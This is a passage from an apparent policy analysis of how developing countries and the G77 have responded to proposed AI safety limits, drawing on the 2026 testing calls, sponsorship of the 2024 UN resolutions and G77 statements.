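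The signatures also mean a little more than those at Bletchley, because a government no longer needed an invitation to a small venue in order to sign. Finland and Norway presumably approached the first signatories but left the text open to leaders of any other country.

### The countries that stayed off the launch list

Eight of the eleven G77 members that signed the Bletchley Declaration were missing at launch: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. None appears to have explained why.

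Developing countries were not the only ones absent from this list. The United States and China did not join, and Britain, which had started the summit series, had not joined by 25 September, nor had Italy or Poland, according to Perspektif.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the same week by several governments that were not on the launch list. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and choose how to deploy them. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Pakistan, a founder of WAICO, took a position somewhere in between in its address to the Security Council.

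The governments did not give these remarks as reasons for staying out of the Call, though the remarks suggest why each might have disliked it. Jaishankar's comes closest to the freedom that Ha-Joon Chang wanted for developing countries in trade. But an Indian company could develop its own model and still have it tested before release.

Jahangir and Hendrix also list a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform that India and Brazil signed alongside the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Barbados. A general reluctance to sign with Western governments therefore doesn't explain the absences from the Call well. Other possible reasons are the Call's content, its sponsors or a lack of time, but the lists alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

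### Paris and Bridgetown in November

A smaller group went further on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which is separate from the text that came out of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its first government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

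The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation by third parties. This partly fills the gap in the September text by giving public authorities a role in deciding what counts as safe. Bahrain was the only G77 member to support these safety limits on the first day, though it had little to lose because it has no frontier developer. The signatories also wanted advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and evaluation methods to be easier for countries in different regions to use, but they committed no money to either aim.

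Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that he also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering markets. The ladder-pulling charge would be stronger against that idea than against anything in the signed texts. For example, a Kenyan company might build a frontier model in 2032 and want to sell it in Europe. If European authorities recognised only a few evaluators, all in rich countries, the company would have to pay one of them or stay out. An evaluator in Nairobi whose results Europe accepted would remove most of the problem, so the September request for "trusted evaluation" in all regions matters more than it first seems to.

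Macron was speaking by video to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN hosted together on 23 November. The hosts combined safety with access, and because Barbados belongs to the G77, this is some evidence against the idea that safety gives way to access when a developing country hosts. Guterres called on states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could put the measures into practice. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

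Guterres spoke for the UN, and the framework has no list of governments endorsing it. The host's prime minister, Mia Mottley, gave better evidence of what a developing country wants. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. She also complained that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. Mottley, like Macron, wanted to attach a safety condition to the sale of AI, and she wanted it as a buyer. Most developing countries will be buyers of frontier models for some time, and buyers have less reason than would-be builders to resent a test.

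The UN's Scientific Panel gave another reason in a brief it released the day before. According to allAfrica, the panel found that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Developers' tests in English won't catch those failures. A government whose people speak these languages can consistently ask for both help with testing and stricter testing.

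### Whether one signature predicts the next

The table covers developing countries that appear on more than one of the lists, with China and the borderline cases at the bottom. A country with an empty cell in the last column may or may not have joined WAICO.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Call for Control, at launch, 2026 | Paris Call, first signatories, 2026 | Known WAICO signatory, 2026 |
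|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chile, India, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | No | |
| Bahrain | No | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Türkiye (outside the G77) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
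| Kazakhstan (outside the G77) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China (separate case) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Ten of the eleven G77 members that signed at Bletchley also signed at Seoul, though the invitations explain much of that overlap. Only three of the eleven (27%) had joined the Call at its launch, compared with under 2% of other G77 members (Bahrain and South Africa). Bletchley signatories were therefore much more likely than other G77 members to back mandatory testing, but most did not. These numbers are very small, and anyone collecting signatures tends to approach the same few diplomatically prominent countries.

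The drop from ten to three is probably the most informative figure here. Most of the earlier signatories were absent when the text came closer to a real rule. That weakens the argument that the Bletchley and Seoul signatures show consent to safety limits. It gives much less support to the ladder-pulling charge, which depends on governments objecting that the limits shut them out.

WAICO membership is harder to use as a predictor. Reports name eleven G77 members besides China among its signatories: Brazil, Brunei, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Laos, Pakistan, Sudan, Togo, Venezuela and Vietnam. None of the eleven backed the Call at launch. This is only weak evidence of two camps, one around China and one around the Nordic countries, because the eleven leave out the ten African founders. Kazakhstan also does not fit the pattern. It signed WAICO's founding agreement in July and asked for mandatory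 tests in September, and neither the Chinese nor the Nordic text gave it a reason to avoid the other.

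## Who sponsored the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the UN General Assembly passed on 21 March 2024. China led the second, 78/311, on AI capacity-building, which passed on 1 July. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so the sponsor lists are the best record of who actively wanted them. Any member state could sponsor them, whereas most developing countries could not sign the Bletchley declaration because Britain had not invited them.

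Thirty-seven developing countries sponsored China's text on access but not the American one, and another 53 sponsored both. Sponsoring only China's text was an easy option for any government that saw talk of safety as a way to shut out late developers, though the 37 did not necessarily choose it for that reason.

### The count

The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors when the UN printed it and 123 by the day of adoption, including the United States and China. China's draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), started with 28 sponsors and finished with 143.

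| | Both | Only the US-led text | Only the China-led text | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G77 members, without China | 53 | 13 | 37 | 29 | 132 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other UN members | 50 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| All UN members | 104 | 19 | 39 | 31 | 193 |

The first row leaves out Palestine, which belongs to the G77 but is only an observer at the UN. Of the borderline cases, Türkiye and Kazakhstan sponsored both resolutions and Mexico sponsored neither.

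Of the 132 developing countries, 66 (50%) sponsored the American text in March and 90 (68%) sponsored the Chinese one in July. Among the 66 that sponsored the American text, 80% also sponsored China's, compared with 56% of the 66 that did not. Sponsors of the American text were therefore more likely to sponsor China's, whereas a split between a safety camp and an access camp would have made them less likely to.

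Officials and broadcasters sometimes claimed more support than the sponsor lists show. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, correctly gave the Chinese text's total as 143 sponsors in *Remarks by H.E. Wang Yi At the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, but said that the Assembly had adopted it "unanimously". India's public broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *UN General Assembly approves first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that all 193 members supported the American text, although 70 of them had not sponsored it.

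### Who came first and who came late

The two drafts had very different initial sponsors. The American draft had 55 when the UN printed it, 21 of them G77 members, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. China's draft started with 28, none of them Western. All but China and Kazakhstan were G77 members, including four of the most populous, Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt and Pakistan. Those four had already sponsored the American draft, so they can't have backed China's because they rejected the American one.

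Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia sponsored both drafts from the beginning. Early sponsorship is slightly stronger evidence of support than late sponsorship, because a state that joins in the last days can see that nearly everyone else has joined. About two-thirds of the developing countries that sponsored the American draft joined late, as did about 70% of those that sponsored the Chinese draft.

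All eleven G77 members that signed the Bletchley Declaration sponsored at least one of the resolutions, and eight of them sponsored both. India and the Philippines sponsored only the American text, and Rwanda only the Chinese one.

### Countries that sponsored only one

The 13 developing countries that sponsored only the American text are Argentina, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, Fiji, Guatemala, Haiti, India, Malawi, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Paraguay, the Philippines and Senegal. They have no obvious shared view of AI, but several had reasons to keep their distance from China. In July 2024 eleven UN members, nine of them in the G77, had diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than Beijing. None of the eleven sponsored China's text, though at the average rate of sponsorship about eight would have. Four of the eleven (Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands and Paraguay) are among the 13.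 India and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China.

India's absence from the Chinese list is the most telling. India had backed the American draft early, and was among the sponsors who issued the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published a week before adoption. India had little obvious reason to object to the Chinese draft, apart from its lead sponsor. The text even speaks favourably of digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems, which India promotes abroad.

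Relations with Washington probably explain why some countries sponsored only China's text. They include Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all under heavy US sanctions, as well as Russia and Belarus, which are outside the G77. News On AIR reported that the United States had negotiated its own text with Russia and Cuba as well as China, but neither Russia nor Cuba sponsored it.

Sanctions can't explain why most of the 37 sponsored only China's text, though. Nineteen of them are African, including Angola, Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda. Overall, 39 African states sponsored China's text and 22 sponsored the American one. The gap might mean that African governments cared more about access than about safety, or that Chinese diplomats worked harder in African capitals, but the lists don't show which. Rwanda signed at Bletchley and again at Seoul in May 2024. Barbados, another of the 37, hosted a summit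 on AI safety with the UN in 2026. Sponsoring only the Chinese text is therefore poor evidence that a government disliked safety rules.

Of the 29 developing countries that sponsored neither resolution, 14 are small island states such as Samoa, Grenada and Seychelles, whose tiny missions in New York deal with hundreds of resolutions a year. The absence of some of the other 15, such as Cameroon, Mozambique and North Korea, is harder to explain, but nothing suggests that they were making a point about AI.

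### What the two texts ask for

A UN resolution has a preamble, which gives reasons and concerns, and numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly makes its requests. A request that "calls upon" states to act is stronger than one that "encourages" them to.

| Subject | Resolution 78/265, led by the US | Resolution 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Encourages testing and risk management before and after release | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; no request for tests |
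| Uses to avoid | States should "refrain from or cease" uses that endanger human rights | Nothing comparable |
| Technology transfer | On "mutually agreed terms" | On "mutually agreed terms" |
| Business environment | Recognises a need to cooperate on a non-discriminatory one | Calls upon the international community to provide one |
| Military AI | Left out | Left out |
| Limit on frontier AI | None | None |

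The American text, which the UN General Assembly adopted in March, is far more detailed on safety. The Assembly encouraged states to promote "evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation" of risks during a system's design and before anyone uses it. It also called for ways for outsiders to report faults and misuse after release, continuing risk management, and investment in safeguards, including physical security. The whole list is weakened by a long preface, under which states should do these things "where appropriate", in line with their national priorities and under their own regulatory approaches. Any measures for testing should also promote innovation.

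The preamble to the General Assembly's July resolution repeats that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and notes that badly designed or malicious ones "could pose potential risks and challenges". The operative paragraphs add only that states should aim to minimise risks and should consider those risks when expanding the use of open-source AI.

The word "safe" covers much more in these resolutions than it did at Bletchley. In March, the Assembly defined safe, secure and trustworthy systems as ones that are also explainable, inclusive, respectful of human rights, protective of privacy and "sustainable development oriented". A government could sponsor this standard mainly because it cared about development. The preamble to the American resolution lists dangers that include wider digital divides, discrimination, false information and, last, accidents and threats from malicious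 actors. The resolution has none of the Bletchley Declaration's warnings about catastrophic harm or loss of control, and six times as many developing countries backed it as backed the declaration.

### A standard that must not hinder

In either resolution, the passage that comes closest to the charge that rich countries use AI safety limits to keep poorer ones from catching up is the second operative paragraph of the American text. In it, the Assembly stressed that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI needs "to promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access to their benefits", particularly for developing countries.

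Such a sentence implies that a safety standard could get in the way of access. Someone in the negotiations evidently wanted to guard against that, though the published text doesn't show who, and it may have been the Americans themselves. The Assembly treated exclusion as a fault that a standard might have and that governments should avoid when they write one. It did not make the charge that safety standards exclude late developers by nature, or that rich countries intend them to. Two years later, Finland and Norway put a similar proviso into their appeal for mandatory testing.

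Governments could quote the sentence to oppose licensing for large training runs or to support cheap, widely available testing.

People who believe the charge might cite a different sentence in China's text. In the preamble, the Assembly emphasised that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. The club of rich countries that Ravindran warned about would plainly violate this principle. A test that every developer had to pass would be easier to defend, unless the cost kept poorer developers out. The sentence was not written with either kind of rule, or any other particular rule, in mind.

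### Refraining from some uses

The strictest words in either resolution are in the fifth operative paragraph of the American text. There the Assembly called on states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, or that puts people's rights, above all those of vulnerable people, at undue risk.

Sixty-six developing countries sponsored the resolution containing that paragraph, which calls for an end to some uses of AI but does not restrict its development. Under it, a police force that identifies protesters with unreliable facial recognition should stop using the system. A company could still train a model of any size, and could probably release it too, provided that it had some lawful use. It would be a stretch to argue that a model able to help make a biological weapon poses an undue risk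 to the right to life, and the paragraph does not appoint anyone to decide.

China's July text has nothing like it. The omission may not mean much, because the Assembly reaffirmed the March resolution in the preamble, and every sponsor accepted that reference.

### Technology on "mutually agreed terms"

Both resolutions recommend transferring technology to developing countries, always "on mutually agreed terms". When Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, introduced the American draft, she said that the United States took those words to mean that transfers would be voluntary (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, verbatim record, 2024). On that reading, a company can decline to share a model or a chip design, and the resolution gives developing countries no claim against it.

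The American text has the stronger wording on help for developing countries. In it, the Assembly called upon states to provide that help, including by "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, technical assistance and money. In the Chinese text, the Assembly only encouraged developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so", presumably including China, to increase such cooperation. The Chinese text is more specific about what the help might be: training, joint laboratories, centres for capacity-building, and support in writing national AI strategies. In it, the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles that developing countries face. Neither text specifies a sum of money or a deadline for providing it.

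In the American text, nominally about safe AI, the Assembly also resolved first to bridge the AI divide between and within countries. The Chinese text begins with nearly the same words. In both preambles, the Assembly supported developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in international discussions of AI governance. A government could therefore sponsor either resolution to ask for access to AI and a place in those discussions.

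### What China meant by a fair business environment

One phrase is nearly identical in both resolutions. In March the Assembly recognised a need for more collaboration to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In July it used firmer wording, calling upon the international community to provide one. Chinese officials valued this version. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put the phrase in its opening sentence.

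Ten days before the adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. On the day of adoption, the ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and did not think they fostered an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese resolution's preamble also includes a line of concern about "actions inconsistent with international law and the Charter" that could hold back AI. Governments often use similar words at the UN to condemn sanctions.

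Fu was complaining about a technology restriction, not a safety limit. At the same press conference, he said the international community needed to take measures to reduce the dangers and risks of AI.

The 90 developing countries on the list did not necessarily share his interpretation. The United States sponsored the same text and did not see it as condemning its own Treasury. Each government could interpret "non-discriminatory" in its own way, which is probably why the phrase was kept through two negotiations.

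### Military AI, and the missing limit

The American text covers only systems "in the non-military domain", and the Chinese one has a similar exclusion. This exclusion avoided the area in which governments, including some developing ones, would have argued hardest over any restraint. It also leaves a gap, because a hospital and an army can use the same frontier model. Fu said the military side was very important too, and that China broadly supported an idea, then under discussion among some countries, for a separate resolution on it.

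Neither resolution contains a safety limit, and neither would slow AI development or require a licence for it. The American text discourages some uses of AI but not the development of any system. The provision closest to a limit encourages states to promote testing before release, but it covers all AI systems, including simple ones such as a crop-disease app, and leaves each state to decide whether testing is appropriate. Frontier AI appears only in passing, when states agree to share information about risks, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". There is no threshold of capability or computing power.

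On a strict reading, neither resolution covers safety limits. This is clear for the Chinese resolution but less clear for the American one. Someone who counted any encouragement of testing as support for limits would place the American resolution near the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the ministers at Seoul went further by planning thresholds.

### The speeches, and one that nobody heard

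Thomas-Greenfield was the only ambassador to speak about AI when the Assembly adopted the American text. She began by saying AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her examples were deepfakes, biased algorithms and lost jobs, so she seems to have meant "existential" loosely. She said companies must be responsible when designing and launching new capabilities, and listed the Bletchley Declaration among the efforts the draft built on. She also said American diplomats had engaged with more than 120 countries over several months and had taken edits from a diverse group of negotiators.

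No developing country spoke for or against the text that day. The Assembly spent most of the meeting on the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination and dealt with AI near the end.

The Mexican delegate, Ms. Curzio Vila, started to explain her country's position on the AI text after the Assembly had moved on to a resolution about peace and trust. The Assembly's president, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, interrupted her because the item was closed. She replied that Mexico had asked to speak while it was still open. Francis said he had been advised that the request came too late, and he didn't let her continue. The official record of the meeting therefore doesn't include Mexico's position. Since Mexico sponsored neither resolution, it may well have been a reservation, but its subject could have been the exclusion of military AI, human rights or many other things.

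Presenting China's draft in July, Fu said that AI was developing fast but that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to it or benefited from it, China Daily reported. He told reporters that China had acted because the gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening, and because it wanted to emphasise the UN's central role in governing AI. He called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and China's as focused on capacity-building, and thanked the United States for its positive role. He criticised investment controls but did not say that safety language was a device for keeping China or its partners down, though he had a good opportunity to do so.

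### Why so many countries sponsored both

The 53 states that sponsored both resolutions may have thought that safe AI and access to AI belonged together, as Fu's word "complementary" suggests. The texts fit this explanation well. In March the Assembly asked for help so that developing countries could take part in building AI, "while ensuring" that systems everywhere were safe. The four African states that sponsored both drafts from the start are the best support for this explanation, because they signed on before most other sponsors had.

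The other explanation is that a state could sponsor both resolutions without giving anything up, since neither would have delayed any model or required any company to share one. Sponsoring both also pleased two powerful governments.

The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence. Countries outside the G77 were about twice as likely as developing countries to sponsor both texts (83% against 40%). Germany, Japan and the United States already had ample access to AI, and they sponsored a resolution about access because they gave up very little by doing so. None of the countries with ties to Taiwan sponsored China's resolution, although several of them are poor and had as much to gain from capacity-building as anyone. If a state's decision to sponsor a text can depend on which country leads it, sponsorship is weak evidence of what the state thinks of the contents.

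The American list still has some value as evidence. Sponsoring is voluntary, and a government that saw "safe, secure and trustworthy" as code for excluding it could have let the text pass without sponsoring it, as 66 developing countries did. The other 66 were willing to be associated with the phrase, at least alongside promises of technology and a warning that safety standards must not hinder access. This suggests that developing countries were not suspicious of safety language in general. It does not show how the same governments would respond to a compulsory test that delayed a model they wanted or were building.

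All five developing countries that later backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing at its launch had sponsored both resolutions. The other 48 countries that sponsored both were not on the launch list, but absence from such a list is weak evidence of opposition. States faced a harder test in November 2026, when the General Assembly divided over AI and they had to vote.

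## What the Group of 77 and China has said as a bloc

The Group of 77 and China neither supported nor opposed any safety limit in the AI passages of ten texts dated from September 2023 to July 2026. Two of the texts are summit declarations, two are declarations that its foreign ministers issue each September, and six are speeches at the first Global Dialogue and the meetings that led up to it. The bloc complained repeatedly about sanctions and other barriers to technology, and in May 2026 it warned about standards in terms fairly close to the ladder-pulling charge.

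### Old complaints at Havana and Kampala

The Group's leaders met in Havana in September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley summit, to discuss science and technology. In paragraph 31 of the G77's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023), they urged conditions that would ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". Digital Watch, in *Havana declaration*, wrongly reported that they had not mentioned AI, and wondered whether they feared that it would distract attention from the digital divide. This mistake is a reason to be careful when interpreting what the bloc does leave out.

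The leaders wrote far more, and more angrily, about being denied technology. They rejected "technological monopolies" and argued that states that dominate information technology should not turn their advances into "tools for containment and suppression". They wanted developing countries to have unrestricted access to information technology equipment, and an immediate end to sanctions, which they said severely impeded science. They also suggested an international framework to give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies.

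These are complaints about technology restrictions, and the leaders were probably thinking of export controls and of American sanctions on countries such as Cuba, their host. Someone could stretch the demand for unrestricted equipment to cover a safety rule, such as one requiring a licence to buy enough chips for a frontier training run.

Four months later the leaders met again in Kampala. By then eleven members had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, but the bloc's wording about AI did not reflect that warning. The G77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024) repeats the Havana sentence on AI and the passage on monopolies almost word for word. It also insists that "identical obligations are not forced on unequal participants", a principle missing from the Havana text. The leaders meant this principle for international commitments in general and did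 not apply it to AI. If it were applied to AI, a licence required of every developer in the world on the same terms would violate it. A threshold that only the largest companies reach would be easier to reconcile with it, at least until a company in a developing country reached it too.

At Kampala the bloc did make an accusation much like ladder-pulling, but about climate policy. The leaders expressed deep concern about protectionist measures that amount to a "disguised restriction on international trade". Their example was border adjustment mechanisms, which are charges on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them. They asked governments to reconsider such climate measures and suspend them. So more than 130 countries can agree, by consensus, that a rule with a good purpose is keeping their products out, but they have agreed on nothing comparable about AI safety. The comparison is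 imperfect because the European Union had already begun to phase in its carbon border charge, whereas nobody had imposed a limit on frontier AI.

### The ministers add a sentence on safety

In the AI paragraph of the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), adopted that September, the foreign ministers welcomed the Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on AI but not the American-led one, although half the Group had sponsored it. They asked for investment and for a meaningful part in decisions and "norm setting" on AI, with the UN at the centre. The paragraph does not mention safety.

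A year later, the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) kept that paragraph nearly unchanged and added another welcoming the new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The ministers ended the new paragraph by encouraging "further efforts" to ensure safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. That single sentence proposes no rule, so it does not count as support for safety limits. Still, the ministers had accepted "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American resolution's title, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bloc regarded the phrase as a trap.

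In 2025 the ministers described different dangers. They said emerging technologies might widen inequality, reinforce "structural dependencies" and erode "public policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. They blamed the technologies for this erosion, not rules about them. But a strict rule written abroad could also erode that freedom, so an opponent of safety limits could quote the ministers' sentence.

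In both years the ministers included AI models that anyone can freely use and adapt among the "digital public goods" that need protection from unfair practices and monopolies. Their call for protection could conflict with a safety limit, such as a licence that barred developers from releasing their strongest models openly. A university in Dhaka, for example, could not then adapt one of those models at low cost. The bloc has not yet taken a position on this conflict.

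### Six speeches for the Global Dialogue

UN members agreed in September 2024 to hold a yearly dialogue on AI governance, as the G77 noted at the time. Iraq, which chaired the bloc in 2025, spoke for it on 26 August that year, when the General Assembly settled the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue (G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025)). The Group gives all such speeches the same title, so readers can distinguish them only by date.

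Iraq delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) on AI governance at the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. The Group wanted AI to be trustworthy and "interpretable", meaning people can understand how a system reaches its results. It hoped the Panel's advice would help developing countries achieve "technological autonomy" and manage risks, but did not name the risks.

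In its statement of 13 January 2026, the G77 said the benefits of AI depend on "fair and inclusive international governance frameworks", which should also let developing countries "establish and scale their own AI capabilities". The charge that safety limits pull up the ladder on developing countries matters most to those with that ambition, because their own companies might have to pass safety tests. But the Group treated international governance as a way to achieve the ambition, not as an obstacle.

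By April 2026, Uruguay was chairing the Group, and the Dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, had circulated a draft programme. In its statement of 8 April, the Group said the draft omitted or gave too little weight to development goals, finance, the environmental costs of data centres, jobs, the accountability of technology companies, and the effect of "unilateral coercive measures" (the UN's term for sanctions imposed without its approval) on developing countries' capacity to build AI. The Group also asked for travel support and for sessions that did not overlap, because many of its delegations are small and could miss much of the meeting despite their right to take part.

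The table separates what the bloc said on each subject in all ten texts.

| Text | Safe AI | Technology restrictions | Standards and rules | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havana, September 2023 | "Ethical, reliable" AI | No limits on access to equipment; end sanctions | A framework with preferential access | More seats in global decision-making |
| Kampala, January 2024 | As at Havana | Against monopolies and sanctions | No identical duties for unequal countries | Developing countries' views in setting the technology agenda |
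| Ministers, September 2024 | Nothing | End sanctions; a non-discriminatory environment for AI | A fair framework for data | A part in setting norms, at the UN |
| Ministers, September 2025 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems | As in 2024 | Keep policy space | As in 2024 |
| 25 September 2025 | Trustworthy, interpretable AI | Nothing | Respect international law | Outcomes that meet developing countries' needs |
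| 13 January 2026 | Reliable, explainable AI | Nothing | Fair international frameworks | Talks led by governments |
| 8 April 2026 | Accountability of companies | Discuss the effects of sanctions on AI | Nothing | Travel support; no overlapping sessions |
| 8 May 2026 | Voluntary approaches not enough | Restricted flows may widen the AI divide | Support development, don't constrain it | A strong voice on norms |
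| 13 May 2026 | Human oversight; accountability of companies | Limited access to technology | No standards beyond countries' capacity | A part in setting standards |
| 6 July 2026 | Safe AI and human oversight | Nothing | Help to put principles into practice | Rules not shaped only by the leaders |

All ten are labelled "says nothing about them" because the definition of a safety limit requires an actual rule. Several passages in the last three speeches come close enough to meeting that definition to need a closer look.

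### Technology flows and voluntary approaches

The earliest relevant remarks are in the G77's statement of 8 May 2026, which Uruguay delivered at a preparatory session on AI's effects on society and on the AI divide. The Group warned that measures which "restrict technology flows" or put "undue constraints" on access to knowledge, innovation, capacity-building and finance "risk widening the AI divide and must be carefully examined".

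The reference to finance suggests that those measures are sanctions, which cut countries off from banks and lenders in a way that safety tests on models do not. They could also include a safety limit such as a ban on the open release of dangerous models, which would restrict a flow of technology. A month earlier the same chair had asked for a discussion of sanctions and AI, and this sentence looks like a milder version of that request. It is also much milder than the 2023 Havana text, in which the bloc's leaders wanted no restrictions at all on equipment, whereas in 2026 their diplomats asked for restrictions to be examined carefully. The word "undue" leaves room for constraints that the bloc would accept.

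A phrase near the end of the speech fits the charge better. The Group wanted frameworks for governing AI to "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". The possible constraint here is rules about AI, not sanctions or export controls. The Group did not claim that any existing or proposed rule would have this effect.

However, the Group also said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and called for adequate safeguards, which suggests that it does not resent regulation as such. By this standard, neither the voluntary testing plan agreed at Bletchley nor the companies' voluntary commitments at Seoul would be enough on its own.

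The Group probably used "systemic risk" more broadly than the EU's AI Act, where the term refers to dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. In the surrounding sentences, the Group raised concerns about biased algorithms, lack of transparency, surveillance, manipulation, discrimination and exclusion. Most of these harms can come from a small model, such as one that decides who gets a loan. A compulsory check for bias before the release of a frontier model would be a safety limit, but the Group specified neither the check nor the models. A reader who gives more weight to the Group's call for compulsory measures could reasonably see the passage as weak support for limits.

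### Standards that countries lack the capacity to implement

Five days later Uruguay spoke for the bloc at the session on safe AI and human rights. In the G77's statement of 13 May 2026, the bloc supported "interoperability", which means making countries' rules compatible so that each can recognise the others' checks. But it said this should not "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement", and that governments should avoid creating "barriers that could further disadvantage developing countries".

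This is the closest the bloc came to charging that the limit itself excludes countries. It said standards could put late developers at a disadvantage. The part about barriers comes close to that charge, while the part about capacity is the familiar complaint about lacking money and skills. The Group put both in the same paragraph as though they were one problem, which they may well be for a ministry with three people working on AI.

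The passage does not quite make the charge. The Group was talking about AI governance in general, and it described a barrier that might arise without accusing anyone of wanting one. It proposed flexible rules, a larger part for developing countries in technical discussions, and help. It did not ask governments to drop safety standards or exempt late developers from them. At Kampala the leaders had reaffirmed "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that rich countries should carry heavier duties on climate. None of the six AI speeches contains that phrase, although it would be the obvious phrase for a bloc seeking lighter duties under an AI treaty.

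The burden of a standard also depends on who has to implement it. If every medical AI tool needed an audit by an accredited laboratory, Malawi would have to find a laboratory, auditors and a regulator to supervise them, but the work would fall mainly on the United States and China if only the largest frontier models needed a test. The Group's warning therefore applies much more to broad standards for all AI than to a limit with a high threshold. It would also apply to such a limit if countries needed their own evaluators before they could buy or sell a tested model, because most of the Group, unlike Singapore, could not provide them.

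In the same speech, the bloc asked for "meaningful human oversight", especially where AI affects people's rights, and for stronger accountability of technology companies. It added that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful if accompanied by" efforts to close the technological divides. The bloc thus linked its request for help to control over AI, but not to any limit on AI.

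### Safe AI with concrete support

Uruguay opened the G77's part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, with a statement on the Group's behalf on 6 July 2026. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and set out four areas for further work, which did not include safety: capacity-building, finance, turning the Dialogue into a place where partnerships begin, and better coordination within the UN.

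The Group recognised the importance of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias "essential", and added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can put them into practice.

The bloc would probably bring this bargain to any future negotiation of a treaty on frontier AI. The Group accepted the principles first and then asked for help, saying that countries need it to carry the principles out. A government that saw human oversight as a way to hold it back would not ask for money to practise it. "Accompanied" is also a fairly soft condition, because it requires help alongside the principles, not before them.

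The passage does not amount to conditional support for safety limits, because human oversight is not in itself a limit. A hospital practises human oversight when a doctor checks an AI system's diagnosis, even if the model is very powerful and nobody tested it before release. The bloc has accepted language that could appear in a safety limit, but with conditions that it would probably want to apply to the limit too.

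The Group also drew on the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, but only for its findings that few countries hold the computing power, data, models and expertise, and that access is uneven. It argued that governance cannot succeed if "those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities" shape it alone. Ravindran made a similar objection to a club of rich countries. The bloc wants a seat in such a club, and a country with a seat might vote for strict rules.

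### What the bloc left out

Neither the six speeches nor the AI passages of the four declarations contain the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", or any phrase about people losing control of AI. The Group mentioned "foundational models", large models that other developers build on, twice, both times on 8 May and as something that developing countries need access to.

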